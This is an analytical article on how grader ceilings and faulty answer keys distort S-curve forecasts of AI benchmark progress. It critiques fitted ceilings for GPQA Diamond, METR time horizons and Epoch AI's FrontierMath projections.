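Assuming a ceiling that is too low causes a larger error in the predicted date than assuming one that is too high by the same amount. In the worked example, where the true ceiling is 90%, assuming 93% brings the predicted date for a score of 85% forward by 2.6 months, while assuming 87% delays it by 5.3 months. The date depends on the logarithm of the gap between the score and the ceiling, which changes more when the gap shrinks from 5 points to 2 than when it grows from 5 to 8.

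A forecaster might take Krakauer's estimate of 92% for GPQA Diamond as a fixed ceiling and fit the curve to early scores. If the true ceiling were 95% and the growth rate 1 per year, the forecast for a score of 90% would be about eleven months late. The fitted curve would never reach 93%, so the forecaster could not predict a date for that score.

Later scores make steady progress look like acceleration. For any assumed ceiling, the growth rate appears to be

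kA(L − S) / (L(A − S)).

If the true ceiling is 90% but a forecaster assumes 87%, the logistic growth rate inferred from the score's current level and slope is 138% of the true rate at a score of 80% and 242% at 85%. The score soon passes 87%, and the forecaster then has to abandon the assumption unless the excess is small enough to be luck. Scores never contradict as clearly an assumed ceiling that is too high, because staying below it could also mean that progress has slowed.

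### When the score arrives and when the ability does

Up to this point, the target has been the score as marked. Many forecasters care more about the share of questions that a system can truly answer, which the misgrading equation calls p. If graders never accept a wrong answer, then S = Lp, and p follows a logistic curve with the same midpoint and growth rate but a ceiling of 1:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m))).

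In the worked example, models become able to answer 95% of the questions at year 1.47. Their benchmark score is then 85.5%, and it will never reach 95%.

The forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% and had only low scores predicted 95% at year 1.52. This was a very poor forecast of the score, but it was less than three weeks late for the ability. The delay is the same at every threshold because the forecaster's curve is the curve for p shifted later by (1/k) ln(1/L). A forecaster with only low scores can therefore predict quite well when an ability will reach a given level, even with the wrong ceiling.

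This agreement disappears once later scores are included. The curve fitted to all six scores reaches 95% half a year after the ability does. A forecaster who extends the latest trend from a score of 85% predicts a date 19 months too late. More data can make the forecast of an ability worse because marking error affects the later scores more.

This result depends on marking errors taking the same share of marks from weak and strong models. When that share shrinks as models improve, as it did on Humanity's Last Exam, scores rise faster than ability. The fitted growth rate is then too high, and an early forecast of when models will reach a given ability can be too soon.

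The distinction also matters for writing forecasting questions. The target in the Metaculus question is 85%, but an AI system able to solve 85% of the FrontierMath problems would have scored only about 48% on the uncorrected ones, slightly less than GPT-5.4 Pro did.

### Thresholds set as a share of the ceiling

A forecaster can avoid most of the early-data error by asking when the best score will reach a given share of the highest obtainable score, whatever that turns out to be. The forecaster then finds the date at which the fitted curve reaches the same share of its own ceiling. Since the height of the ceiling drops out of the formula for such a date, the only error left is the shift in the midpoint,

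(1/k) ln(A/L).

The error in the predicted date depends on whether the threshold is expressed as a score or as a percentage of the ceiling. In the worked example, a score of 85% is 94.4% of the true ceiling. Asked when the score will reach 85%, the forecaster gives a date six months too early, but the same curve gives a date 19 days too late when the question is about reaching 94.4% of the ceiling.

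Pharmacologists make a similar choice when they measure how strongly a drug inhibits cell growth. Even very potent compounds rarely stop all growth, so the curve of effect against dose levels off below 100%. *Cheburator Software for Automatically Calculating Drug Inhibitory Concentrations* distinguishes between an absolute measure, which is the dose that gives 50% of the inhibition the test could show, and a relative measure, which is the dose that gives half of the inhibition the compound can achieve. A compound that levels off at 40% has a relative value but no absolute one, because it never reaches 50%. Similarly, an S-curve gives no date for a score above the benchmark's ceiling, because the curve never reaches that score.

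According to *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, relative doses mostly suit continuous responses, while the absolute dose is usually more relevant for yes-or-no outcomes. Benchmark questions are mostly marked right or wrong, so this advice would favour a fixed score over a share of the ceiling. However, whether it applies depends on why the curve levels off. If some insects survive any dose of a poison, they really are alive, and a farmer wants to know the dose that kills half of all the insects. Under a grader ceiling, the missing marks belong to answers that were correct, so a share of the ceiling is closer to what the benchmark was built to measure.

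Forecasters can't tell whether a score meets a relative threshold until they know the ceiling. On FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, 90% of the ceiling was a score of 81% when Epoch AI assumed that a tenth of the problems were faulty, and 51% after the 2026 review.

Using a relative threshold, such as 90% of the ceiling, also doesn't correct a curve that late scores have already stretched. The curve fitted to all six scores reaches 90% of its ceiling five months after the true curve does. Dividing every score by the true ceiling before fitting fixes this, because ln(S/(L − S)), where S is the score and L is the true ceiling, rises at a constant rate k along the whole curve. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses this kind of rescaling, but for a model tested on both versions of FrontierMath, it uses only the score on the corrected version.

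### The same mistake in experiments on perception

Psychologists who study perception met this problem long before AI forecasters did. In a typical experiment, an observer says which of two displays contains a faint pattern, and the share of correct answers rises along an S-curve as the pattern gets stronger. Observers sometimes blink or lose concentration and miss even an obvious pattern. These errors, called lapses, keep the top of the curve below 100%. The standard formula has the same form as the misgrading equation, with the lapse rate in place of b, but for years many researchers set the lapse rate to zero.

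Wichmann and Hill (2001) showed how much a single lapse can change a fitted curve. Their imaginary observer sees patterns at six strengths, about 50 times each, and makes no mistakes at the highest strength until the last trial, when a blink leads to a wrong guess. The score at that strength drops from 100% to 98%. If the fitted curve has to rise to 100%, its slope falls from 1.045 to 0.560. If the curve may level off slightly below 100%, the slope is 1.062, almost unchanged.

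The large change comes from fitting by maximum likelihood, which selects the curve that makes the observed answers most probable. Near the top, a curve with a ceiling of 100% gives an error almost no probability, so a single error there greatly reduces the curve's likelihood. The only way to make the error more probable is to lower the curve at that point, and with the ceiling fixed, that requires flattening the whole slope.

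Wichmann and Hill simulated observers with known curves and lapse rates from 0 to 5% to see whether ordinary experiments had the same problem. They used seven arrangements of six pattern strengths, with 20 to 160 trials at each strength. They fitted every data set twice, once with the lapse rate fixed at zero and once with it free to vary between 0 and 6%. This made 336 combinations, and they simulated each one 2,000 times.

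With the lapse rate fixed at zero, the fits underestimated the slope by up to 30%. They misplaced the threshold, the pattern strength at the middle of the curve, by up to about 8% of the range tested. The bias was worst when the experiment included patterns that an attentive observer would nearly always detect. Likewise, when a benchmark's assumed ceiling is too high, high scores do the most to stretch the fitted curve.

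More trials narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value without reducing the bias, and with 960 trials the true value was often outside the 95% interval. Fixing the lapse rate at 2% or 4% instead of zero helped only when the true rate was within about one percentage point of the assumed rate. Benchmark forecasters usually have so few records that chance alone makes their dates uncertain, so a ceiling that is wrong by a point or two will often matter less to them, except for thresholds close to the ceiling.

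Letting the lapse rate vary removed nearly all of the bias in these simulations when there were enough trials, but Prins (2012) could not reproduce that part of the result in *The psychometric function*.

Wichmann and Hill define threshold and slope on the curve that remains after removing guesses and lapses, because they want to measure the observer's perception. The equivalent for a benchmark is predicting when models will reach a given level of ability, rather than a given score.

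### Easy tasks and time horizons

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI agents, found a similar effect in its time-horizon measurements. An AI model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a logistic curve to each model's success rate against task length. The curve approaches 100% for very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. METR notes that a 90% success rate on tasks where the curve predicts 99.9% is enough to make the fitted curve much shallower.

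METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top-performing model it had measured, and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The model's estimated 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had only improved. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve much steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. Opus 4.6 was unusually sensitive because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of its curve. Among the models METR tried this on, only Opus 4.6 had a substantial drop in its 50% horizon.

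In an earlier note, METR (2026) put the long-run trend at one doubling of the time horizon every six to seven months. At that pace, the difference between 9 and 12 hours equals nearly three months of progress, and the change in the 80% horizon equals about half a year.

METR also tried fits that are less sensitive to a few surprising failures. One multiplies the whole curve by 0.995, so even the easiest task has a small chance of failure. Others minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the results, which gives much less weight to errors near the top. Across the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

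For very high thresholds, no choice of curve would help. METR pointed out in an earlier note that if faulty tasks made a benchmark level off at 98%, the estimated 99% time horizon of every model, however capable, would be zero.

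## Whether the ceiling can be estimated from the scores themselves

A forecaster who does not know the ceiling, L, can estimate it from the scores along with k and m. This rarely works until the scores have clearly started to level off. Before the midpoint, curves with very different ceilings fit the same scores almost equally well.

### Early scores fit almost any ceiling

Let S′ be the rate at which the score rises. For a logistic curve with no floor,

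S′/S = k(1 − S/L).

The left side is the growth rate relative to the current score. Plotted against S, it is a straight line that starts at k and falls to zero when S reaches L. Estimating the ceiling means extending that line until it reaches zero. Early scores all lie near the start of the line, so a small error in its slope greatly changes the estimated ceiling.

One curve has a ceiling of 100%, a growth rate of 1 per year and its midpoint at year 0. A second has a ceiling of 60%, a growth rate of 1.08 per year and its midpoint at year −0.74. A third has no ceiling and grows exponentially at 0.85 per year.

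| Year | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 60% | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| −1 | 26.9% | 25.8% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 41.4% | 62.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 52.1% | over 100% |

On the first four dates, the curves differ by at most about one percentage point. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a score of 26% has a standard error of 2 points, so nobody could tell the curves apart. A year later, the curves differ by more than 20 points.

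This example assumes that a curve with a ceiling must be logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem is worse without that assumption. Some S-curves grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, so even an unlimited number of perfectly accurate scores from before that point would not reveal the ceiling. A benchmark could behave similarly if 60% of its tasks needed a skill that models were gaining and the rest needed one that they had not begun to acquire, because the early scores would come entirely from the first group of tasks.

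Sandberg and colleagues also simulated the simpler case of a truly logistic curve. The curve had a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and its midpoint at time 0, and they sampled it at five times, from −5 to −1. They added random noise to each point with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than the first three true values. They then estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, initially treating all values between 0 and 2 as equally likely. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average was 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

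These results are weaker than they look, partly because the starting assumption has an average of exactly 1, so a forecaster with no data would have given the right answer. Supplying the growth rate improved the average estimates, but it may not have made single estimates more accurate. If the standard deviations describe the spread between repetitions, the typical error of a single estimate was about 0.18 without the growth rate and 0.19 with it.

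In another test, Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. Until the epidemic reached its real midpoint, the fitted midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast. Since a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the latest value. Real forecasts have failed for similar reasons. In July 2020, one group used a logistic model to predict 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, and by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

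A close fit does not make the estimated ceiling reliable. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* describes logistic fits to French case counts from March 2020. R², a common measure of fit, was above 0.99 for every fit, yet leaving out the most recent days changed the fits more than leaving out the earliest ones. In a series of benchmark records, the most recent point is often a single model's score.

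Sandberg and colleagues' simplest advice is not to forecast from fitted S-curves. They recommend that people who have to forecast anyway use independent knowledge of the ceiling or of the process behind the curve. Without that knowledge, they would treat a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth starts to slow very early. Under that rule, if a benchmark's best score is 35% and the fitted ceiling is 70%, the real ceiling could be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

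### How the estimate improves as the curve bends

Scores contain much more information about the ceiling once they pass the midpoint. The next table shows how quickly the estimate improves for a benchmark with a true ceiling of 100% and a growth rate of 1 per year. The forecaster gets a new score every six months, starting four years before the midpoint, and each score has a standard error of 2 points.

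| Latest score | Number of scores | Standard error of the estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 7 | over 200 points |
| 50% | 9 | 39 points |
| 73% | 11 | 10 points |
| 88% | 13 | 4 points |
| 95% | 15 | 2 points |

These figures come from the usual linear approximation, so the first one means only that the scores contain almost no information about the ceiling. They are also a best case, because they assume progress follows a logistic curve exactly. Even then, the forecaster cannot tell a ceiling of 92% from one of 100% until the best score is around 90%, when there is little left to predict.

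Under a well-known and more optimistic rule of thumb, the error in the estimated ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. The rule comes from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994), which reports about 35,000 fits to simulated data that Modis carried out with Alain Debecker. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) repeats the rule but puts the confidence at 95%.

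The rule leaves out the number of data points, which matters a great deal for benchmarks. In the example above, a forecaster at the midpoint would need about 90 scores instead of nine to estimate the ceiling to within 20% with 90% confidence. Even that margin is too wide to detect most grader ceilings, because around a true ceiling of 90% it runs from 72% to 108%. A forecaster who does not know the ceiling also cannot be sure that the data cover half of the curve.

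Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis warned of this after some 15,000 to 20,000 fits of his own, and added that noisy data make the bias worse. He compensates by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. On a benchmark, this bias could easily be mistaken for a grader ceiling, since both produce an estimate somewhat below 100%. S-curves fitted to SWE-bench and the blogger titotal's refit of the RE-Bench scores have the same weakness.

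### The fitted ceilings for MMLU, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval

Krakauer estimated ceilings of 94% for MMLU from seven records, 92% for GPQA Diamond from eight, and 104% for HumanEval from ten. For each benchmark he compared a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line by their AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower values are better, and differences of less than about 2 are usually too small to matter.

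| Benchmark | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |
| HumanEval | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |

On MMLU, the logistic curve with a 94% ceiling is barely better than a straight line, which has no ceiling. On GSM8K and MATH, the straight line had the lowest AIC, so Krakauer reported no ceiling for either.

Only GPQA Diamond shows a clear bend, and even that depends on how heavily extra parameters are penalized. The logistic curve has four parameters (floor, ceiling, midpoint and growth rate), which is a lot for eight scores. The standard small-sample correction adds 30 to the logistic curve's AIC and 6 to the line's, which would make the line the better choice. Eight scores are therefore too few to measure a ceiling, though this doesn't show that progress is linear.

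Krakauer's MMLU estimate does agree with the audit by Gema and colleagues, who found errors in 6.49% of the questions. Subtracting that from 100% gives a ceiling of 93.5%, half a point below Krakauer's. The agreement may be luck, because an S-curve fits the scores hardly better than a straight line, and because models can earn marks on some faulty questions.

GPQA Diamond offers a better test because newer models have been tested on it and have scored above 92%. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*, an online list of results reported by AI companies, gives 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and 94.4% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Both scores predate Krakauer's April 2026 paper. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page is 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra.

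The earliest of these scores could be lucky results under a ceiling of 92%, since scores in Epoch AI's own tests on GPQA Diamond carried uncertainties of about 2 to 3 points. Luck is a poor explanation for Astra's 96.3%. That score does not match a whole number of correct answers out of 198, so it must be an average over several runs, which reduces the effect of chance. Under a ceiling of 92%, a perfect answerer would be marked wrong on about 16 questions, but Astra was marked wrong on about seven.

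So 92% was too low, at least as a hard ceiling. It could still be a soft ceiling if models have learned to reproduce wrong answers in the answer key, which is possible because the questions are public. If they have not, the key rejects correct answers on at most about 4% of the questions.

HumanEval's estimated ceiling of 104% is impossible as a score, but it is an ordinary result when the scores have not leveled off enough to locate the ceiling. If a forecaster capped the estimate at 100%, it would probably come out at exactly 100%, which looks more sensible but would come from the cap rather than from the scores.

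Estimates of the ceiling may never improve for some benchmarks, because the last few scores are the most informative about it, and evaluators are losing interest by the time those come in. Artificial Analysis, for example, already lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy test.

### A fitted ceiling for METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons have no maximum, so a forecaster who fits an S-curve to them has to estimate the ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) estimated it from the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had described the growth as exponential and reported that an S-curve would put the midpoint far in the future. The paper fitted an S-curve to the same kind of data and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, already in the past.

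They do not state the ceiling, but it must be twice the curve's height at the midpoint, which falls in early June 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's estimates for two models released around then: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 (April) and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 (July). The curve typically missed the measured horizons by about five minutes, so its height at the midpoint was probably about 1 hour 45 minutes. That implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours.

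METR's measurements had already passed this level. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest horizon in mid-January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which is missing from Ge and colleagues' data. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. Its 95% interval was very wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower end is well above three and a half hours.

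*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error is unlikely to explain the gap, because it would also shift the older horizons and, with them, the fitted ceiling. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

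The result closely matches the pattern Sandberg and colleagues describe. The fitted midpoint fell a few months before the last data point, and the ceiling was soon too low. The error measure also matters. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons had the most influence on the curve. METR had fitted its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling from one minute to two the same weight as a doubling from one hour to two.

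Ge and colleagues presented their curve to show that the data could support a plateau as well as exponential growth, not as a firm forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They also proposed a second model, which multiplies an S-curve for basic capabilities by another for reasoning. In that model, the reasoning curve reaches its midpoint in June 2026, and the combined curve stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026.

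The evidence since then has so far favoured continued growth. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in its November update and found some capabilities still improving exponentially, although models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes another report from that month, in which METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plateau implied by the first curve did not occur, though a new one could still come.

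### Is the grader or the AI system the limit?

Even if the scores have levelled off and the forecaster knows the exact height of the plateau, the scores alone cannot show why. By the misgrading equation, if graders accept no wrong answers but reject a fraction b of correct ones, and the models' true ability levels off at P, the score levels off at (1 − b)P. A plateau of 90% could therefore mean that models can answer every question but graders reject a tenth of their correct answers, or that the grading is perfect and models can answer only 90% of the questions. Both explanations produce the same score on every date, so more scores cannot distinguish them.

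People still read plateaus as facts about AI. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a 2026 essay, argues that GPQA Diamond scores, taken at face value, are evidence of slowing improvement. Its author considers whether models are running out of questions to get right, but not whether some answer keys may be wrong.

The measuring scale can also change the shape of a curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 AI systems' results on 228 of METR's tasks and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily for longer ones. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady progress in ability would look like a slowdown once models passed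 30 minutes.

Fithian could find this only because he had results for individual tasks. Such results also help to locate grading errors. A question is worth checking if several strong models give the same answer and the answer key differs, or if stronger models do worse on it than weaker ones. But models can share a misconception, and they can all fail a question because it is hard, so someone still has to check the answers.

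Regrading gives a direct estimate. Suppose that a model scores S and experts find that a share r of its rejected answers were correct. If no wrong answers were accepted, the model truly solved

p = S + r(1 − S)

of the questions, and the grader ceiling is S/p. Take a score of 88% on 500 questions, which leaves 60 rejected answers. If 45 of them turn out to be correct, p is 97% and the ceiling is about 91%. If only 15 are correct, p is 91% and the ceiling is about 97%. In the first case, checking a random 20 of the 60 answers would already give the ceiling with a standard error of about one point. The curve fit in the earlier example had a standard error of 4 points at the same score, after six years of data.

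This estimate assumes that graders are as likely to reject correct answers on questions the model cannot yet solve as on those it can. It also works less well for weak models, because most of their rejected answers really are wrong. With a ceiling of 90% and a score of 30%, only about one rejected answer in twenty would be correct. Checking the answer keys for a random sample of questions avoids this problem, so it can be done before any model does well. However, reviewers can miss errors in very hard questions, as they did on FrontierMath.

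A second benchmark of the same skill, with its own questions and grading, can help show whether scores have leveled off because of the benchmark or the models, without an audit. If scores level off on one benchmark but keep rising on the other, the models are probably still improving and something about the first benchmark is holding its scores down. If both level off at the same time, short of full marks, a limit in the models becomes more likely. The comparison is clearest when the second benchmark is a corrected version of the first, because the skill and most of the questions stay the same.

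GPQA Diamond has no such twin, but FrontierMath allows a rough comparison. GPT-5.5 reportedly scored 93.6% on GPQA Diamond and about 75% on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored less than three points higher on GPQA Diamond but about 23 points higher on Tier 4, where OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives it 98%. Mathematics and science are different skills, so we can't tell from this how much of the remaining gap on GPQA Diamond comes from wrong answer keys. But the large gain on Tier 4 makes a general stall in AI progress an unlikely reason for the flat scores on GPQA Diamond.

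## Epoch AI's extrapolations to 2030 and the claim that the ceiling matters little

In September 2025 Epoch AI published *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It uses logistic curves to predict when AI systems will solve benchmarks in software, mathematics and biology. Epoch AI fixed the ceiling of every curve at a perfect score and argued that a lower true ceiling would make little difference. On FrontierMath, where later scores allow the best test, this argument was roughly right for scores up to about 50%. But Epoch AI also projected a score of 70%, which the benchmark's faulty problems had made unattainable.

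### How Epoch AI drew the curves

Epoch AI chose benchmarks that were clearly relevant to a field of research and where AI systems had already begun to improve. The software benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. The mathematics benchmarks were FrontierMath and two American school competitions, AIME, which has whole-number answers, and USAMO, which requires proofs. The biology benchmarks were PoseBusters, which tests predictions of how a small molecule binds to a protein, and ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. Epoch AI also included a curve for interactions between arbitrary pairs of proteins, but only as an illustration, and called it highly uncertain.

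Epoch AI took scores from leaderboards and model announcements, kept those from models that had plausibly been the best when their results came out, and rescaled them between random guessing and a perfect score. It then fitted a logistic curve to the scores over time, with no other inputs, such as computing power or data quality. It used some judgement in choosing the scores. The mathematics curves leave out specialised systems such as AlphaProof, and the PoseBusters curve includes only "blind" results, where the program is not given the part of the protein that the molecule binds to.

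Epoch AI concluded from these curves that AI systems were on course to solve SWE-bench in 2026, RE-Bench in 2027 and FrontierMath as early as 2027. It expected PoseBusters to follow in the next few years and open-ended biology questions by 2030, with large uncertainty. Epoch AI does not say in its appendix on method what score counts as solved, although the dates depend on that score.

### The argument about ceilings

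According to Epoch AI, label noise (mistakes in the official answers) may make a perfect score unachievable on many benchmarks, and nobody knows the highest plausible score on RE-Bench. But most of the data points are below such a ceiling, so Epoch AI did not expect the ceiling to make a large difference to the fit.

The first premise is correct, but Epoch AI greatly underestimated the amount of label noise in FrontierMath. At the benchmark's launch, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in twenty, which they compared with the error rates of other major benchmarks. FrontierMath's answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one, but this doesn't prevent errors in the answer key.

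If one in twenty had been the true rate, the argument would have worked well. At a growth rate of 2.5 per year, roughly what Epoch AI's FrontierMath projection implies, a ceiling of 95% delays a score of 70% by less than three weeks, and a ceiling of 90% delays it by about six weeks. With the 57% ceiling implied by the 2026 review, the score never reaches 70%.

The second premise is true of almost any benchmark, so the ceiling's effect depends on how far below it the scores are. The best FrontierMath score in October 2025 was 29%, which is low compared with a ceiling of 90% but about half of a ceiling of 57%. If the ceiling is 57%, a forecaster who assumed 100% would by then have measured a growth rate about 30% too low. Knowing that *most* points are below the ceiling is also little reassurance, because the latest few are the closest to it and affect the forecast most.

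The claim that the ceiling matters little is reasonable as a claim about fit, since curves with almost any ceiling can fit early scores. But Epoch AI's report uses the fitted curves to predict when benchmarks will be solved, and those dates depend on the top of the curve, where it approaches the ceiling. The appendix recommends the method mainly for benchmarks that have reached mid-range scores.

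### A curve that never reaches 1.5

Epoch AI gives the same reasoning in a footnote on RE-Bench. It set 100% at a normalised score of 1.5, the low end of its estimate of the highest possible average, and wrote that this choice had little effect because scores were not yet near saturation.

Whether that is true depends on what "solved" means. A later analysis by Epoch AI, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, averaged the maximum scores for the seven RE-Bench tasks and got 1.82. If a curve fitted to low scores has a growth rate of 2 per year, raising its ceiling from 1.5 to 1.82 delays the date for reaching any given share of the ceiling, such as 90%, by only five weeks. But it brings forward the date for reaching a fixed score of 1.4 by about seven months. The curve with the 1.5 ceiling never reaches 1.5, even though that was the bottom of Epoch AI's range for what was possible.

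### What the prediction bands leave out

Epoch AI drew a 90% prediction band around each curve, meant to contain nine in ten future scores if the trend continued. The band's width reflects the scatter of past scores around the curve, which Epoch AI assumed to be normally distributed, and the uncertainty in the fitted parameters, the growth rate k and the midpoint m. The band does not account for error in the ceiling.

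The omission matters most near the top. For a curve with a ceiling of 1, a small error δm in the midpoint changes the predicted score by about

kS(1 − S)δm,

and a small error δk in the growth rate changes it by about

(t − m)S(1 − S)δk.

Both contain the factor S(1 − S), which shrinks towards zero as the score approaches 1. An error δL in the ceiling changes the predicted score by about SδL, which keeps growing as the score rises. With a growth rate of 2 per year, the effects in percentage points are as follows.

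| Error | Effect at a score of 50% | Effect at a score of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint wrong by three months | 12.5 | 2.4 |
| Growth rate wrong by 0.3 per year | 0 | 2.1 |
| Ceiling wrong by 5 points | 2.5 | 4.8 |

In the middle of the curve, the error in the ceiling, which the band omits, is small compared with the error in the midpoint. At 95%, it is the largest of the three errors, but the band is narrower there, which makes the forecast look more certain. Epoch AI did warn that the total uncertainty was higher than the bands suggest.

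### FrontierMath: the right curve for the first half of the climb

A month after the report came out, Epoch AI wrote that its curve for FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 reached 70% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI showed the bands only as shading on a chart, but this statement is precise enough to test. The slowest curve consistent with it rises from the 29% record in mid-October 2025 to 70% at the end of June 2026. That curve has a growth rate of about 2.5 per year and reaches 90% in January 2027, which agrees with the report's "as early as 2027".

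| Date | Slowest curve consistent with the projection | Best score on the original problems | Best score as a share of the 57% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | 29% | 29% | 51% |
| End of December 2025 | 40.5% | 40.7% | 71% |
| March 2026 | 51–56% | 50% | 88% |
| End of June 2026 | 70% | 57% at most | 100% at most |

Scores stayed close to this curve up to March. If Epoch AI's curve instead reached 70% by the end of March, it would have been at about 47% at the end of 2025, six or seven points above the record score. People without a fitted curve did equally well over this range. The median prediction for the end of 2025 was 40% in a survey of 421 forecasters that Epoch AI analysed.

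After March, the curve rose above the highest obtainable score, and by the end of June it was at least 13 points higher. A wide uncertainty band might still have included the highest obtainable score then, but by January 2027 the gap would be 33 points and the band should be narrowing, so the ceiling alone was enough to make the forecast fail.

The same projection was too cautious as a forecast of mathematical ability. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original problems in Tiers 1–3, and Doroshenko, who compiles benchmark results in a newsletter, lists it at 82% on the corrected ones. So a model released in March was already 12 points above the level Epoch AI had projected for the first half of the year.

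Ability may have passed 70% as early as the end of 2025, but this date is less certain. Dividing the 40.7% record by the 57% ceiling gives 71%. GPT-5.4 Pro's two scores suggest a slightly higher effective ceiling of 61%, which would lower the result to 67%. The two ceilings may differ by chance, or because the model earned some marks on faulty problems.

The correction also seems to have affected models in much the same way. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed similar. The misgrading equation predicts this pattern when errors are unrelated to which model is answering. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, weaker models lost a larger share of their marks.

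### Which scores count

The choice of which scores to include could have changed the FrontierMath forecast much more than a ceiling of 90% instead of 100%. Around the end of 2024, the record jumped from 2% to 24% when OpenAI reported a result for its o3 model. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI ran its own tests on a version with 180 problems instead of 290, and may have used a better program or more computing power. A forecaster who accepted that score and drew a logistic trend from it to the 29% of October 2025 would not have expected 70% until about 2031.

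Test settings can change scores too. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 25% with the usual limit on how much text a model could process and 29% with ten times that limit. The model reached the lower limit on only 3% of the problems, so some of the difference was probably luck. Epoch AI made the higher limit standard in November 2025 and reran a selection of recent, strong models. If a series mixed the two settings, some of the apparent progress would come from the change in the limit.

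### The other curves

AIME is a case where a ceiling of 100% was right. Epoch AI already described the exam as largely solved in 2025. In June 2026, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed a score of 100% for Claude Opus 4.8 on that year's exam. The previous record of 99.17% equals one wrong answer in 120. Given the perfect score, there is no sign that the answer key rejects correct answers, and the record fits a curve approaching 100%.

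Epoch AI wrote only that USAMO might soon follow AIME, which is too vague to mark as right or wrong. A grader ceiling is more likely on USAMO than on AIME, because graders have to judge whether each step of a proof is complete, and they can disagree.

The target date for the biology forecasts has not yet passed. ProtocolQA has the greater risk of a low ceiling because Epoch AI plotted results from a version without multiple-choice options. A grader therefore has to decide whether a free-form answer matches the reference, and a procedure may have more than one sensible correction. If ProtocolQA scores grow slowly, even a ceiling somewhat below 100% will matter. At a growth rate of 1 per year, a ceiling of 90% delays a score of 85% by about a year, a large part of the time left before 2030.

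PoseBusters compares predictions with structures measured in experiments, so errors in those measurements could also keep a perfect program below 100%. No one has yet specified a test for the illustrative curve for arbitrary protein pairs, so it has no answer key to audit and no ceiling to estimate. Epoch AI noted that this curve would depend on the details of the benchmark.

### How Epoch AI has treated ceilings since

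In October 2025, Epoch AI allowed for 10% of FrontierMath problems being faulty but did not change its 70% projection. It found the projection more believable because different models had together already solved 57% of the problems.

That inference was weaker than it looked, because the pooled share doesn't show whether the remaining problems are solvable. If graders accept no wrong answers, it is only a lower bound on the ceiling. Here the models could gain almost no more marks, so they were no closer to 70% than before.

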